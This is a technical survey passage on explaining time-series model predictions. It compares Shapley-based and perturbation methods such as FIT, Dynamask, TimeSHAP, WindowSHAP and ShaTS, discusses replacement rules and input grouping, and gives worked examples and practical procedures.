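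Six of the eight perturbation and gradient methods in the first six rows of the table score exactly 0.00 on $f_1$, so they separate mediated from direct influence. ShapTime clearly fails. TS-MULE fails with a score of 0.01, although the preprint counts the same score as a success for Dynamask on $f_2$. With a threshold of 0.05, TS-MULE would pass on $f_1$ and $f_2$, and Dynamask would miss the direct influence. TimeSHAP is adapted to sequences, but it gets the same verdict as the flat KernelSHAP on every model.

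All eight fail on $f_3$, but whether this counts against them depends on the dispute about fidelity. A model can easily end up like $f_3$, because training on two perfectly redundant inputs cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. If the sensor behind $x_1$ broke, the forecast of $f_3$ would change and that of $f_1$ would not. Independent replacement detects this difference, which on-manifold evaluation rules out. The preprint also proposes checking explanations on real data by changing an input for which the explanation shows no arrow and holding the rest fixed, which should leave the forecast unchanged. On $f_3$, this check would reject the verdict that the preprint calls correct.

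Exact dependence is also a problem for conditional separation. When $X_2 = \delta X_1$, each cell determines the other, so neither adds information once the other is known. The condition therefore requires zero attribution for both cells, even though the forecast depends on them, and the attributions can no longer add up to the prediction. The preprint still draws an arrow from $x_2$.

Conditional Shapley values are the same for $f_1$ and $f_3$ on the exact data, as on-manifold evaluation requires, but they give $x_1$ half the credit, which violates conditional separation. *RelShap* (2026) gives a related example in which a first input determines a second, but not the reverse, and half of the second input's contribution moves to the first.

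A simpler calculation passes all three tests. The analyst replaces only $x_1$, with draws from its distribution given all the other cells, and records the average change in the forecast as the score. The forecast does not change for $f_1$. It does not change for $f_3$ either, because $x_2$ determines $x_1$ and every draw therefore equals the real value. For $f_2$ the change is $\gamma\,(x_1 - \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid x_2])$, which has an average size of 0.36 with the parameters above. For a single forecast, this score is zero in exactly the cases where the preprint's graph has no arrow. The preprint suggests conditioning on all the other inputs, but it lists finding a score that meets both conditions as its central open problem. The main difficulty in practice is estimating the conditional distribution. Redundant cells also all score zero, as they do in ordinary ablation.

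The preprint's remedy is a transition tensor, an array with one entry for each combination of source variable, source step and target variable. If the model forecasts several steps ahead, the array has a further dimension. A weather window of 14 variables and 24 steps needs 14 × 14 × 24 = 4,704 entries for one forecast step, compared with 336 cells in the window. The preprint averages the array over many windows and draws an arrow for each entry whose average is far enough from zero. If the entries are signed attributions, positive and negative ones can cancel. The independent attribution $\gamma\,(x_1 - \mu_1)$ averages exactly zero, so the direct influence in $f_2$ would be missed unless the analyst took absolute values before averaging.

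The tensor also adds less than the proposal suggests. Running a flat method once for each forecast fills the same array. With one variable and one forecast, the array is just the flat list. The tensor has no entry for the effect of $x_1$ on $x_2$, so it cannot show mediation. The methods' results differed in this test because of how they evaluated the model, not the shape of their output.

### FIT: replacements from a learned generator

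FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, is an early method that tried to keep replacements realistic. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed it for models that issue a new probability at every step. It measures how much of the latest change in the prediction one new observation can account for:

1. Train a generator, a recurrent network that reads the history up to step $t-1$ and outputs a joint normal distribution for the variables at step $t$.
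2. Run the model on the history up to $t-1$ and again up to $t$. Measure the change between the two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
3. Keep the real value of the variable of interest at step $t$. Draw the other variables at that step from the generator, given the history and the kept value.
4. Run the model on each draw and average the predictions.
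5. Subtract the divergence that remains between the full prediction and this average:

$$I = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\bigr).$$

Here $X_{0:t}$ is the history up to step $t$ and $x_{S,t}$ is the kept observation. The score is highest when the kept observation alone reproduces the new prediction.

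Suppose the generator expects a heart rate of 90 and a blood pressure of 110, each with a standard deviation of 10, and a correlation of −0.5. The real heart rate is 110. In step 3, the draws for blood pressure centre on 100 instead of 110, and their standard deviation falls to 8.7. The replacement values are therefore consistent with both the history and the relation between the variables. FIT keeps the variable of interest and replaces the others, although the July 2026 preprint mistakenly describes it as replacing the variable of interest.

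In 2020, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated series in which the relevant variable changes with a hidden state. They counted only the moments of change as important. FIT reached an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best alternative reached 0.57. On simpler data with occasional spikes, FIT had the best AUROC but did worse on AUPRC, a measure that is more demanding when important cells are rare. Its AUPRC was 0.87, while replacing removed observations with random values of the same variable gave 0.93. The three variables in that test were independent of one another, so modelling their relations could help little.

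On hospital records, removing the 50 observations that FIT ranked highest reduced the AUROC of a mortality model by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the next-best method. For a model that predicts treatments, a gradient-based method did better than FIT.

FIT's design may partly explain its zero on $f_2$. It scores an observation only by its effect on the prediction at the same step, and $x_1$ affects a forecast that the model makes one step later. Tonekaboni and colleagues left delayed effects to future work. The same-step limit cannot be the whole explanation, because WinIT handles delays and also gave zero. The result may also depend on how the preprint adapted FIT, which compares probability distributions, to $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, which output plain numbers. A method that always returned zero would get the same three scores, so FIT's correct scores on $f_1$ and $f_3$ are weak evidence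 in its favour.

### Dynamask: a mask over smoothed values

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, replaced cells with smoothed versions of themselves. Their method, Dynamask, learns a mask with one number $m_{t,d}$ between 0 and 1 for each cell. The altered cell is

$$\tilde{x}_{t,d} = m_{t,d}\,x_{t,d} + (1 - m_{t,d})\,\mu_{t,d},$$

where $\mu_{t,d}$ is the variable's average over the surrounding steps. A mask value of 1 keeps the cell and 0 replaces it with the average. There is also a version that blurs the series, and one that uses only past values, for forecasting.

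All mask values start at 0.5. The algorithm runs the model on the altered window, compares the output with the original prediction, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \lambda_a \,\bigl\|\mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a\bigr\|^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,d} |m_{t+1,d} - m_{t,d}|.$$

The first term keeps the prediction close to the original. The second pushes the mask to select a fraction $a$ of the cells by comparing it with $r_a$, a list of zeros and ones in which that fraction are ones. The third is optional and discourages masks that change abruptly between time steps. The weight $\lambda_a$ typically grows from 0.1 to 100 over 1,000 rounds, so the early rounds identify useful cells and the later ones push the mask values toward 0 or 1. The user can repeat the process to find the smallest $a$ that still reproduces the prediction to a chosen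 accuracy.

In 2021, Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a version of the hidden-state task in which one cell is important at every step. Dynamask reached an AUROC of 0.93 and integrated gradients reached 0.91. FIT did much worse, but it measures changes in the prediction, and most of the important cells in this task were unrelated to a change of state.

They also tested the methods on formulas that use a known set of inputs, in windows of 50 steps and 50 variables. They left out FIT because the formulas output numbers instead of probabilities. Every method had almost perfect precision, but Dynamask's recall was 0.58 and 0.68 in two settings, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. These figures average recall over all possible thresholds, after scaling each method's scores from 0 to 1. This favours masks, whose values cluster near 0 and 1, over attributions that correctly vary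 in size.

Smoothing removes sudden changes but leaves steady levels unchanged. In the window (1, 1) the average is also 1, so masking $x_2$ changes nothing and gives Dynamask no basis for selecting it, although the model is $f = x_2$. A heart rate that stays at 140 for two days would cause the same problem.

Smoothing doesn't guarantee realistic windows either, although the preprint groups Dynamask with methods that use conditional samples. If the data follow $X_2 = 0.5\,X_1$ exactly, smoothing the first cell of (1, 0.5) gives (0.75, 0.5), which cannot occur in this data. The zero on $f_3$ therefore doesn't show that Dynamask stays on distribution.

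### Conditional attribution for anomalies

The right comparison is easier to choose for anomaly detection, because an operator who gets an alarm wants to know which sensor departed from its normal behaviour, given what the rest of the plant was doing. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) take replacement values from records of normal operation. For each sensor $j$, they find the three normal windows that best match the anomalous one on all the other sensors. They copy all of sensor $j$'s readings from each match into the anomalous window and average the resulting drops in the anomaly score. Distances between raw windows of 50 steps are noisy, so they compress each window to 8 or 10 numbers before searching.

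This is the same one-at-a-time conditional replacement that passed the three-model test, applied to sensors instead of cells. For the two-step example it gives (0, 0.2). Given $x_1 = 1$, the expected value of $x_2$ is 0.8, so only 0.2 of $x_2$ is unexpected. The two attributions don't add up to the prediction, but an operator who wants to know what was abnormal has little need for the predictable part.

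Mishra and colleagues prove that the gap between conditional and independent attributions is at most $L \cdot W_1$, where $L$ limits how steeply the anomaly score can change and $W_1$ is the average distance values must move to turn one replacement distribution into the other. In the two-step example, the gap for $x_2$ is 0.8 and the bound is 0.81. The inequality is symmetric, so it cannot show which attribution is right, although Mishra and colleagues describe the gap as a bias of independent replacement.

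They tested the method on attacks against SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors. The score is the average share of the true causes among the three top-ranked sensors.

| Method | Share found, SWaT | Share found, computing cluster | Seconds per window, SWaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.311 | 18.7 |
| ShaTS, a Shapley method for time series | 0.393 | 0.915 | 21.8 |
| Matched normal windows (8-number version) | 0.537 | 0.948 | 22.0 |

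On SWaT, ShaTS achieves 70% of the new method's improvement over KernelSHAP without searching for matching windows, so better replacement values can explain only part of that improvement. The new method's top three sensors included none of the true ones for 14 of the 36 attacks with results.

Shapley averaging does not always help find a faulty sensor. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) compares it with a simpler test that scores each sensor alone. For two correlated sensors, the paper proves that the Shapley test is worse in some cases of strong negative correlation and better in some cases of strong positive correlation.

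### A procedure for choosing a replacement

The choice of replacement depends on the question the explanation has to answer. In the two-step example, each question leads to a different pair of attributions.

| Question | Replacement rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model itself use? | independent, Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| Which observations pointed to this prediction, directly or through later ones? | conditional, Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.6 |
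| What did each observation add that the others did not predict? | conditional, one at a time | 0 | 0.2 |

1. **Pick the row that fits the question.** If users will want to act on the answer by changing an input, use the first.
2. **Measure the dependence.** Predict each cell from its neighbours and from the other variables at the same step. If the predictions are hardly better than the variable's average, the two Shapley versions will nearly agree, and independent replacement is cheaper.
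3. **For independent replacement, use real background windows.** Fill all the gaps in a coalition from the same window, and average over many windows. Then compare the jumps at the seams with the jumps in real series. If most are larger than anything in the data, the attributions depend heavily on how the model behaves off distribution.
4. **For conditional replacement, test the source of the replacement values.** A normal distribution may do for roughly linear data, a trained generator for more complicated series, and matched windows where there are plenty of normal records. Hide known cells in fresh windows and check that the draws cover the true values about as often as they should. If the explanation has to be available in real time, use only past values.
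5. **Run a second rule on a few dozen windows.** A cell with no credit under independent replacement and a good deal under conditional Shapley values has mediated influence. A cell with credit under independent replacement and none under one-at-a-time conditional replacement is redundant on real data, as $x_1$ is in $f_3$, but the model would still react if that input failed.
6. **State the rule and the background data next to the attributions.** Readers are unlikely to spot a poor choice from the output. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values, most of which differed in their replacement rule, in 3,735 case reviews of non-sequential data. The explanations made reviewers more confident, but no version made their decisions more accurate.

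## Grouping time steps and variables to cut the number of inputs

A Shapley calculation can treat any block of cells as one player, so that the cells either all keep their real values or are all replaced. Larger blocks mean fewer players, fewer model calls and fewer numbers to read. But merging cells hides their individual contributions and can change the attributions of inputs outside the block.

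### Whole variables, whole events and selected cells

TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues built on KernelSHAP, can explain a prediction by variable, by event or by cell. It switches off a variable by setting it to its training average at every step, and an event by setting all of that event's variables to their averages. A window of 60 events and 10 variables then has 10 inputs to score at the variable level and 60 at the event level, instead of 600. The variable attributions and the event attributions add up to the same total.

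Ten variables have only 1,024 coalitions, but 60 events have about $10^{18}$. TimeSHAP therefore merges old events that contribute little, using a pruning algorithm:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event and treat the older and the recent part as the only two players.
2. Run the model on all four coalitions and compute the older part's exact Shapley value:

$$\phi_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{old}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{old, recent}) - v(\text{recent})\bigr].$$

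3. If $|\phi_{\text{old}}|$ is below a tolerance $\eta$, merge the older part into one player and stop. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat.

Two of the four outputs are the same for every split, so each further split takes only two new model calls. In the running example $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, suppose all 50 readings are 1 and their replacement values are 0. The older part is worth 0.031 if it excludes the last six steps and 0.016 if it excludes the last seven. A tolerance of 0.025 therefore keeps the last seven steps separate and merges the other 43.

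TimeSHAP tests whether the earliest steps are unimportant before merging them, rather than assuming that they matter least, as Nayebi and colleagues claim. But an important early event keeps $\phi_{\text{old}}$ above the tolerance, which prevents the algorithm from merging any of the unimportant events after it. The test also uses only the older part's net value, so if one old event adds 0.3 to the prediction and another subtracts 0.3, the algorithm merges both as unimportant.

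At the cell level, TimeSHAP prunes first and then picks out the variables and events whose attributions exceed a threshold in absolute value. In the example that Bento and colleagues give, pruning merges the first 53 of 60 events, and three variables and two events pass the threshold. The 600 cells then form 3·2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 13 groups:

| Content of the group | Groups | Cells in each |
|---|---|---|
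| One selected variable at one selected event | 6 | 1 |
| The rest of a selected variable | 3 | 5 |
| The rest of a selected event | 2 | 7 |
| All other cells of the seven recent events | 1 | 35 |
| The pruned events | 1 | 530 |

Thirteen groups have 8,192 coalitions, which is few enough to run every one. The method assumes that important cells belong to both an important variable and an important event.

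### The bank-fraud study

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on the account-takeover model described earlier, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The data contained about 20 million events, of which 70% were logins, 20% transactions and 10% changes to account settings. On test data, the model caught 79.9% of the fraud with a false-positive rate of 0.89%. The researchers measured the effect of pruning on 1,000 sequences the model had flagged, using up to 32,000 coalitions per explanation.

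| | No pruning | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.025$ | $\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of events | 138.5 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Mean number of events | 182.1 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| Longest sequence | 2,187 | 1,132 | 1,130 | 879 |
| Sequences short enough for exact values | 10% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative deviation over ten runs | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The relative deviation is the standard deviation of an attribution over repeated runs, divided by its mean. At the chosen tolerance of 0.025, the relative deviation fell from 1.71 to 0.98. This is still a lot of noise, since the typical deviation is about as large as the attribution.

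Part of the fall may also come from averaging in sequences with at most about 15 events, which get exact values that do not vary between runs. If the figures are averages over all sequences, the longer ones (90% of sequences before pruning and 41.7% after) had a mean deviation of 1.71/0.90 = 1.9 before pruning and 0.98/0.417 = 2.35 after it. Pruning would then have helped mainly by making more sequences short enough for an exact calculation. The sequences that stay long are the hardest to explain, so pruning need not have increased the deviation for any individual sequence.

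The latest event's 41% share of the score corresponds to a mean attribution of 0.28. The four events before it averaged between 0.03 and 0.13. Older events averaged about zero, but some up to 20 steps back had large attributions. In one flagged sequence of 47 events, which the model scored at 0.57, the latest transaction contributed 0.36 and a transaction four events earlier contributed 0.17. The three logins between them contributed almost nothing. The latest transaction's unusually high amount, a single cell out of more than 2,000, contributed 0.21.

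TimeSHAP gave the client's age a high attribution, which led to an independent bias audit that found more false alarms for older clients. This is good evidence that the variable-level attributions can reveal a real problem. TimeSHAP also gave an attribution of zero to two variables that turned out to be constant in the data, but this was guaranteed, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing.

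The evidence for the event-level attributions is weaker. They matched a pattern that fraud analysts know, but the model could have flagged those accounts for other reasons. The study had no known correct attributions to check against and did not compare TimeSHAP with another method, and its data are private. The 41% figure also depends on using averages as replacement values, and it describes only the first alarm in each flagged sequence.

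*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapted TimeSHAP to intensive-care records with irregular measurements and a new prediction at every step. Nayebi and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on three hospital datasets and found that it did about as well as their own method on one and worse on the other two.

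### Fixed, sliding and dynamic windows

That method, WindowSHAP, groups neighbouring time steps of each variable separately, so each player is a stretch of one variable. It then divides each stretch's Shapley value equally among its cells. WindowSHAP has three versions.

The fixed version divides each variable's time series into segments of equal length. The brain-injury records cover 62 variables over 120 hours, so the chosen segment length of 20 hours gives 6 × 62 = 372 players instead of 7,440.

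Fixed boundaries can split an episode, so the sliding version moves a single stretch along the window. At each position, every variable has two players, the part inside the stretch and the part outside it. A cell's attribution is averaged over all positions where the stretch covers it. With a 15-hour stretch that moves 8 hours at a time, the brain-injury records need 15 calculations with 124 players each.

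This averaging spreads sharp effects over neighboring time steps, and the attributions may no longer add up to the prediction. Suppose only the second of three readings matters, and it contributes 1. A stretch of two steps includes that reading in both possible positions and gets a value of 1 each time, so each cell it covers gets ½. The averaged attributions are (½, ½, ½) instead of (0, 1, 0), and they add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

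The dynamic version starts by treating each variable, over the whole input window, as one player. It computes the Shapley values, halves every stretch of time whose value exceeds a threshold $\delta$, and repeats until no value exceeds $\delta$ or the number of stretches reaches a limit. This gives fine detail only where the attributions are large. The published pseudocode compares the signed value with $\delta$, so a stretch with a large negative value would never split. Comparing the absolute value instead fixes this.

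The threshold is hard to set because the values add up to the gap between the prediction and the base value, so a threshold that suits a prediction of 0.9 may be far too high for one of 0.1. Nayebi and colleagues acknowledge this and searched for the best settings on each dataset. KernelSHAP has no such settings in their comparison, which may have given WindowSHAP an advantage. WindowSHAP's clearest success was on brain-injury monitoring data with 360 steps, where altering the cells it ranked highest raised the model's error more than twice as much as altering those ranked highest by KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP.

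TSHAP, which Le Nguyen and Ifrim presented at ECML PKDD 2025, simplifies the sliding approach for series with one variable. It treats a segment and the rest of the series as the only two players and computes the segment's exact Shapley value with the four-coalition formula that TimeSHAP uses for pruning. For a 200-step series, with a 20-step segment that moves 5 steps at a time, this takes 76 model calls for each background series. A second version, TSHAP ROI (regions of interest), keeps the segments whose value exceeds 10% of the largest value, joins those that touch, recomputes one value for each region and sets all other values to zero.

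The values are exact only for these two-player games, and each segment belongs to a different game. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the highest of 50 equal readings, every segment of five readings gets ½. Dividing this equally within each segment gives each reading 0.1, so the 50 readings total 5, although the prediction is only 1 above the base value. Ten fixed segments in a single game would get 0.1 each, for a total of 1.

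The table shows how TSHAP and WindowSHAP performed in Le Nguyen and Ifrim's test on artificial series. Precision is the share of highlighted steps that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant steps that the method highlights.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall | Seconds for 30 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding segments | 0.906 | 0.486 | 0.975 | 5.95 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 5.95 |
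| WindowSHAP, fixed | 0.802 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 533.99 |
| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.909 | 0.542 | 0.975 | 9.32 |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.694 | 55.91 |

Both sliding methods have low precision because of the smearing. TSHAP ROI mostly removes it but misses some relevant steps. The fixed windows took nine minutes, but sampled Shapley values for ten segments reached the same similarity in eight seconds. Dynamic WindowSHAP did much better when the task was to predict a number instead of a class, reaching a similarity of 0.87. Its default threshold may have suited the larger outputs of that task.

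The results on real data are less clear. On five public datasets, TSHAP's sliding segments had the best average score in a test that replaces the most relevant tenth of a series. But on the dataset of wine measurements, they scored 0.059, while random attributions scored 0.154.

### Groups that someone can act on

The user can also define the groups before the calculation, to match the parts of the system that an operator can inspect. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) does this for an LSTM that detects attacks on SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. Each window covers ten seconds and 69 inputs, or 690 cells, which ShaTS can group by instant (10 groups), by sensor or actuator (44), or by stage of the treatment process (6).

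ShaTS was compared with KernelSHAP on the 21 attacks the model had detected. KernelSHAP was run on individual cells, and its attributions were then summed for each sensor or stage. ShaTS ranked an attacked sensor or actuator first in 14 attacks and KernelSHAP in 6. ShaTS ranked the attacked stage first in 19 and KernelSHAP in 8. In one attack on a chemical sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total attribution and KernelSHAP gave it 17.8%. In another attack, ShaTS attributed the attack to the wrong valve but the right stage.

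The two methods in this test also differed in how many coalitions they could use. KernelSHAP had 3,428 coalitions for 690 cells, about five per cell. ShaTS could use up to 880 for each sensor, and enough for the six stages to cover every coalition, so the stage values were exact apart from the choice of background data. Some of KernelSHAP's errors may therefore come from sampling noise, which more coalitions might have reduced.

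The advantage in running time is easier to interpret. With 2,000 coalitions and 40 background windows, ShaTS took nearly the same time for windows of 2 to 60 seconds, because the number of sensors stayed at 44. As the windows got longer, KernelSHAP soon took more than one second per window, which is too slow for a plant that records new readings every second.

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that grouping can improve accuracy as well as speed. The study explained week-long forecasts of electricity load using a variant of WindowSHAP with one player for each of the seven past days and one for each of six other variables, such as temperature and the hour of the day. This reduced 2,184 inputs to 13. An explanation took 3.5 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for PermutationSHAP, which adds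 individual inputs in random orders.

On artificial data with known Shapley values, the grouped method's average error in variable importance was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for PermutationSHAP and 11.1 for KernelSHAP. The comparison is fairly direct because all three methods explained the same transformer and drew replacement values from background data. However, the known Shapley values accounted for dependencies between inputs, which may favour groups that keep a whole day intact.

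Hertel and colleagues also trained a transformer, SHAPformer, to make forecasts with any of the groups missing. It needs no replacement values and can run all 8,192 coalitions of 13 groups in 0.6 seconds, but training it takes two to thirteen times as long as training the other transformers in the study. The number of coalitions still doubles with each added group.

### What happens inside and outside a group

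A group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model multiplies three readings, $F = x_1 x_2 x_3$, where the real values are all 1 and the replacement values are all 0. As separate players, the readings get ⅓ each. If the analyst merges the first two, the output is 1 only when both the pair and $x_3$ have their real values, so each gets ½. The pair's value falls from ⅔ to ½, and $x_3$ rises from ⅓ to ½, although the model and the readings are the same.

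*Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) describes this as a choice between tying a group's value to its members' individual values and letting a variable's value change with how the others are grouped. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) likewise treats conflicts between different partitions as the core problem in valuing groups. In a time series, an episode's share of the credit can therefore depend on how many segments it is split into. In the product example, splitting the pair raises its total from ½ to ⅔. Dynamic WindowSHAP splits stretches with large values, so for models like this one it can enlarge the differences it finds.

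*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) argues that adding up the members' values and merging the members both often miss dependencies within the group. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) describes the Owen value, which keeps the group's value and divides it among the members by applying the Shapley rule a second time inside each group. In the product example, it gives ¼ to each of the merged readings and leaves $x_3$ at ½.

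Opposite effects are a more serious loss of detail. Consider a model that looks for signs of shock, in which the heart rate rises while the blood pressure falls:

$$F = 0.3\,\bigl[(\text{HR}_2 - \text{HR}_1) - (\text{BP}_2 - \text{BP}_1)\bigr].$$

Suppose that both measurements are one unit above average at both steps, and that the replacement values are the averages, which count as zero. The model is additive, so merging cells simply adds up their attributions:

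| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Whole step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every variable and every time step gets a score of zero, although the model uses all four cells. TimeSHAP's cell grouping would select none of them, and dynamic WindowSHAP would never split either variable.

The zeros are correct for each group as a whole. This patient's heart rate is high but stable, and its readings together do not raise the predicted risk. The zeros would mislead an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the first heart-rate reading were wrong. Nayebi and colleagues count such cancellation within a group as an advantage, because it removes opposite attributions on neighbouring steps. This is reasonable when those attributions are sampling noise. But a model that responds to changes also produces them, and the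 group's value alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Time-consistent Shapley values

Villani and colleagues reduce the number of coalitions without merging the time steps. They treat the variables as players in a game that unfolds over time, an idea borrowed from game theory. The players agree at the start how to divide the payoff, then receive their shares in instalments that give no player a reason to leave early. Each instalment is a variable's attribution at one time step.

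The calculation has three stages:

1. Compute each variable's Shapley value $\phi_i(0)$ by switching its whole history on or off, as TimeSHAP does.
2. For each step $t$, keep the real values of all variables up to $t$ and switch only what comes later. This gives $\phi_i(t)$, the value of the rest of variable $i$'s history. At the end of the window, $\phi_i(T) = 0$.
3. Credit variable $i$ at step $t$ with the drop in this remaining value:

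$$c_{t,i} = \phi_i(t-1) - \phi_i(t).$$

A variable's credits add up to $\phi_i(0)$. Each step requires $2^D$ coalitions, so the total is $T \cdot 2^D$ instead of $2^{TD}$. With 50 steps and ten variables, this is 51,200 instead of $3 \times 10^{150}$. With 62 variables, one step would have more than $10^{18}$ coalitions, so the analyst would still have to sample.

The result is different from a flat explanation because the past always comes back before the future. With a single variable, $c_t$ is the change in the output when step $t$ returns after all the earlier steps and before all the later ones. A flat Shapley value averages over every order. Two-step models with real values of 1 and replacement values of 0 show the difference:

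| Model | Flat values | Time-consistent values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | ½ and ½ | 0 and 1 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |

In the product, the output does not change until the second reading arrives, so that reading gets all the credit. In the maximum, the first reading already determines the output. The time-consistent values show when the prediction formed as readings were added in order, with later readings still at their replacement values. This suits a doctor who wants to know when the record began to indicate danger. It is a poor guide to which reading the model needs most, since the product needs both equally. The last step gets the same credit as in an explanation that freezes the hidden state $h_{T-1}$, and the credits for earlier steps account for the history that such an explanation leaves in the base value.

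Villani and colleagues tried the method on an LSTM with ten-step windows of household electricity data. The results looked very different from KernelSHAP's, with much larger spikes early in the window. Villani and colleagues interpret the value at the earliest step as a variable's overall importance and the value at the latest step as the prediction's sensitivity to that step. This interpretation fits the remaining values $\phi_i(t)$, not the credits $c_{t,i}$. If the plots show remaining values, large numbers early in the window would be expected because they cover nearly the whole history. The study did not test which method describes the model better.

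### Choosing the boundaries

The number of segments a series is cut into seems to affect the quality of the explanations more than the method of choosing them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza et al., 2025) found this by comparing eight methods on five datasets with four classifiers. Segments of equal length, which take no computation to find, usually did as well as or better than those from algorithms that look for natural breaks. The main exception was a dataset of starlight measurements, where some algorithms produced very uneven segments and the ranking of the methods depended on how the test altered the data.

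Kim and Park found some benefit in boundaries that follow the data. Their method, GroupSegment-SHAP, first groups variables that depend strongly on one another in the training data. It then looks for points in each window where the distribution of a group's values shifts, and cuts that group there. Different groups can therefore have different boundaries. On data from an electrical transformer, they switched off each part of the method in turn and measured how much the model's error grew when they deleted the highest-ranked cells:

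| | Cuts at detected shifts | Equal-length segments |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent variables grouped | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Each variable separate | 18.15 | 20.79 |

Grouping the variables helped with both kinds of segment. Cutting at detected shifts helped only when the variables were grouped, and otherwise made the result worse. The grouped versions averaged 24 players and the others 41.

The full method also had the best deletion scores on all four of Kim and Park's datasets, ahead of TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP, TSHAP and KernelSHAP. The comparison with KernelSHAP may be unfair. The running-time test used at most 50 samples, far too few to determine the values of 896 cells. If the quality test used similar budgets, KernelSHAP could not have estimated those values reliably. GroupSegment-SHAP recovered the relevant cells best on artificial data, but Kim and Park point out that those cells formed exactly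 the kind of blocks the method is designed to find.

When a classifier responds to characteristic shapes, such as a particular heartbeat, the segment boundaries can follow those shapes. *ShapeX* (2025) learns short typical patterns, called shapelets, finds where each one matches the series, and computes Shapley values for the matching segments.

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Start with units that the reader can check or change, such as a sensor, a transaction or a day. If the question is about timing, don't merge the whole history of a variable into one player.
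2. Work out how many groups the computation allows. Fifteen groups have 32,768 coalitions, which is often few enough for an exact calculation. With more groups, sample several coalitions per group and repeat the run to see how much the values vary.
3. Cut the time axis into equal segments, and move a boundary only for a known reason, such as a change of medication or a machine restart. Group variables that depend strongly on one another, unless the reader needs to tell them apart.
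4. Merge old steps only after testing them. Compute the older part's value at several splits, as TimeSHAP does, and check that it stays small at all of them. A value that is near zero at one split and large at an earlier one is a sign of opposite effects.
5. Look for opposite effects inside the groups, including those with values near zero. If gradients are available, compute integrated gradients for the cells and compare the sum of their absolute values with the absolute value of their sum. In the shock example, the heart rate has 0.6 and 0. Without gradients, split each group in half and recompute.
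6. Shift all the boundaries by half a segment and run the explanation again. If an episode gains or loses much of its credit, report it as a broad region or use smaller segments.
7. Report the value of each group together with its length. For a map of single cells, divide the value by the number of cells, which Papadeas and colleagues found to improve the scores of uneven segments. Mark the group boundaries on the map, because the equal values inside a group come from the division and not from the model.

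## Showing which variable, which moment and which order mattered

Grouping inputs makes an explanation faster to compute and easier to read, but sometimes a doctor or engineer needs to know which single reading mattered. In the best-known test of saliency maps, which score every cell, the maps usually marked the right time steps but failed to distinguish between the variables within them. Even an accurate map doesn't show whether the order of events mattered.

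### The right steps, too many variables

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) compared ten saliency methods on artificial data in which they knew where the signal was. They filled windows of 50 steps and 50 variables with random noise or another artificial series. In most datasets they then added 1 to certain cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Those cells formed a box, either in the middle of the window or moving from window to window, or were confined to a few steps or a few variables. The team trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer models on 70 such datasets and tested the saliency methods on the models that classified more than 95% of windows correctly.

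Most of the saliency maps marked the informative time steps. Within those steps they marked nearly every variable, whether or not it carried signal, so recall across variables was high and precision very low. The type of model affected map quality more than the saliency method did. For the LSTM, masking the top-ranked cells reduced accuracy barely faster than masking random ones.

The benchmark scores a map against the cells that carry the signal, but the model may not use all of them. When the noise has a variance of 1, the average of three informative cells gives the right class 96% of the time, and the larger boxes contain more than 875 informative cells. A map that marks only a few of them could therefore describe the model correctly and still have low recall. This doesn't explain the low precision, unless the models also respond to cells without a signal.

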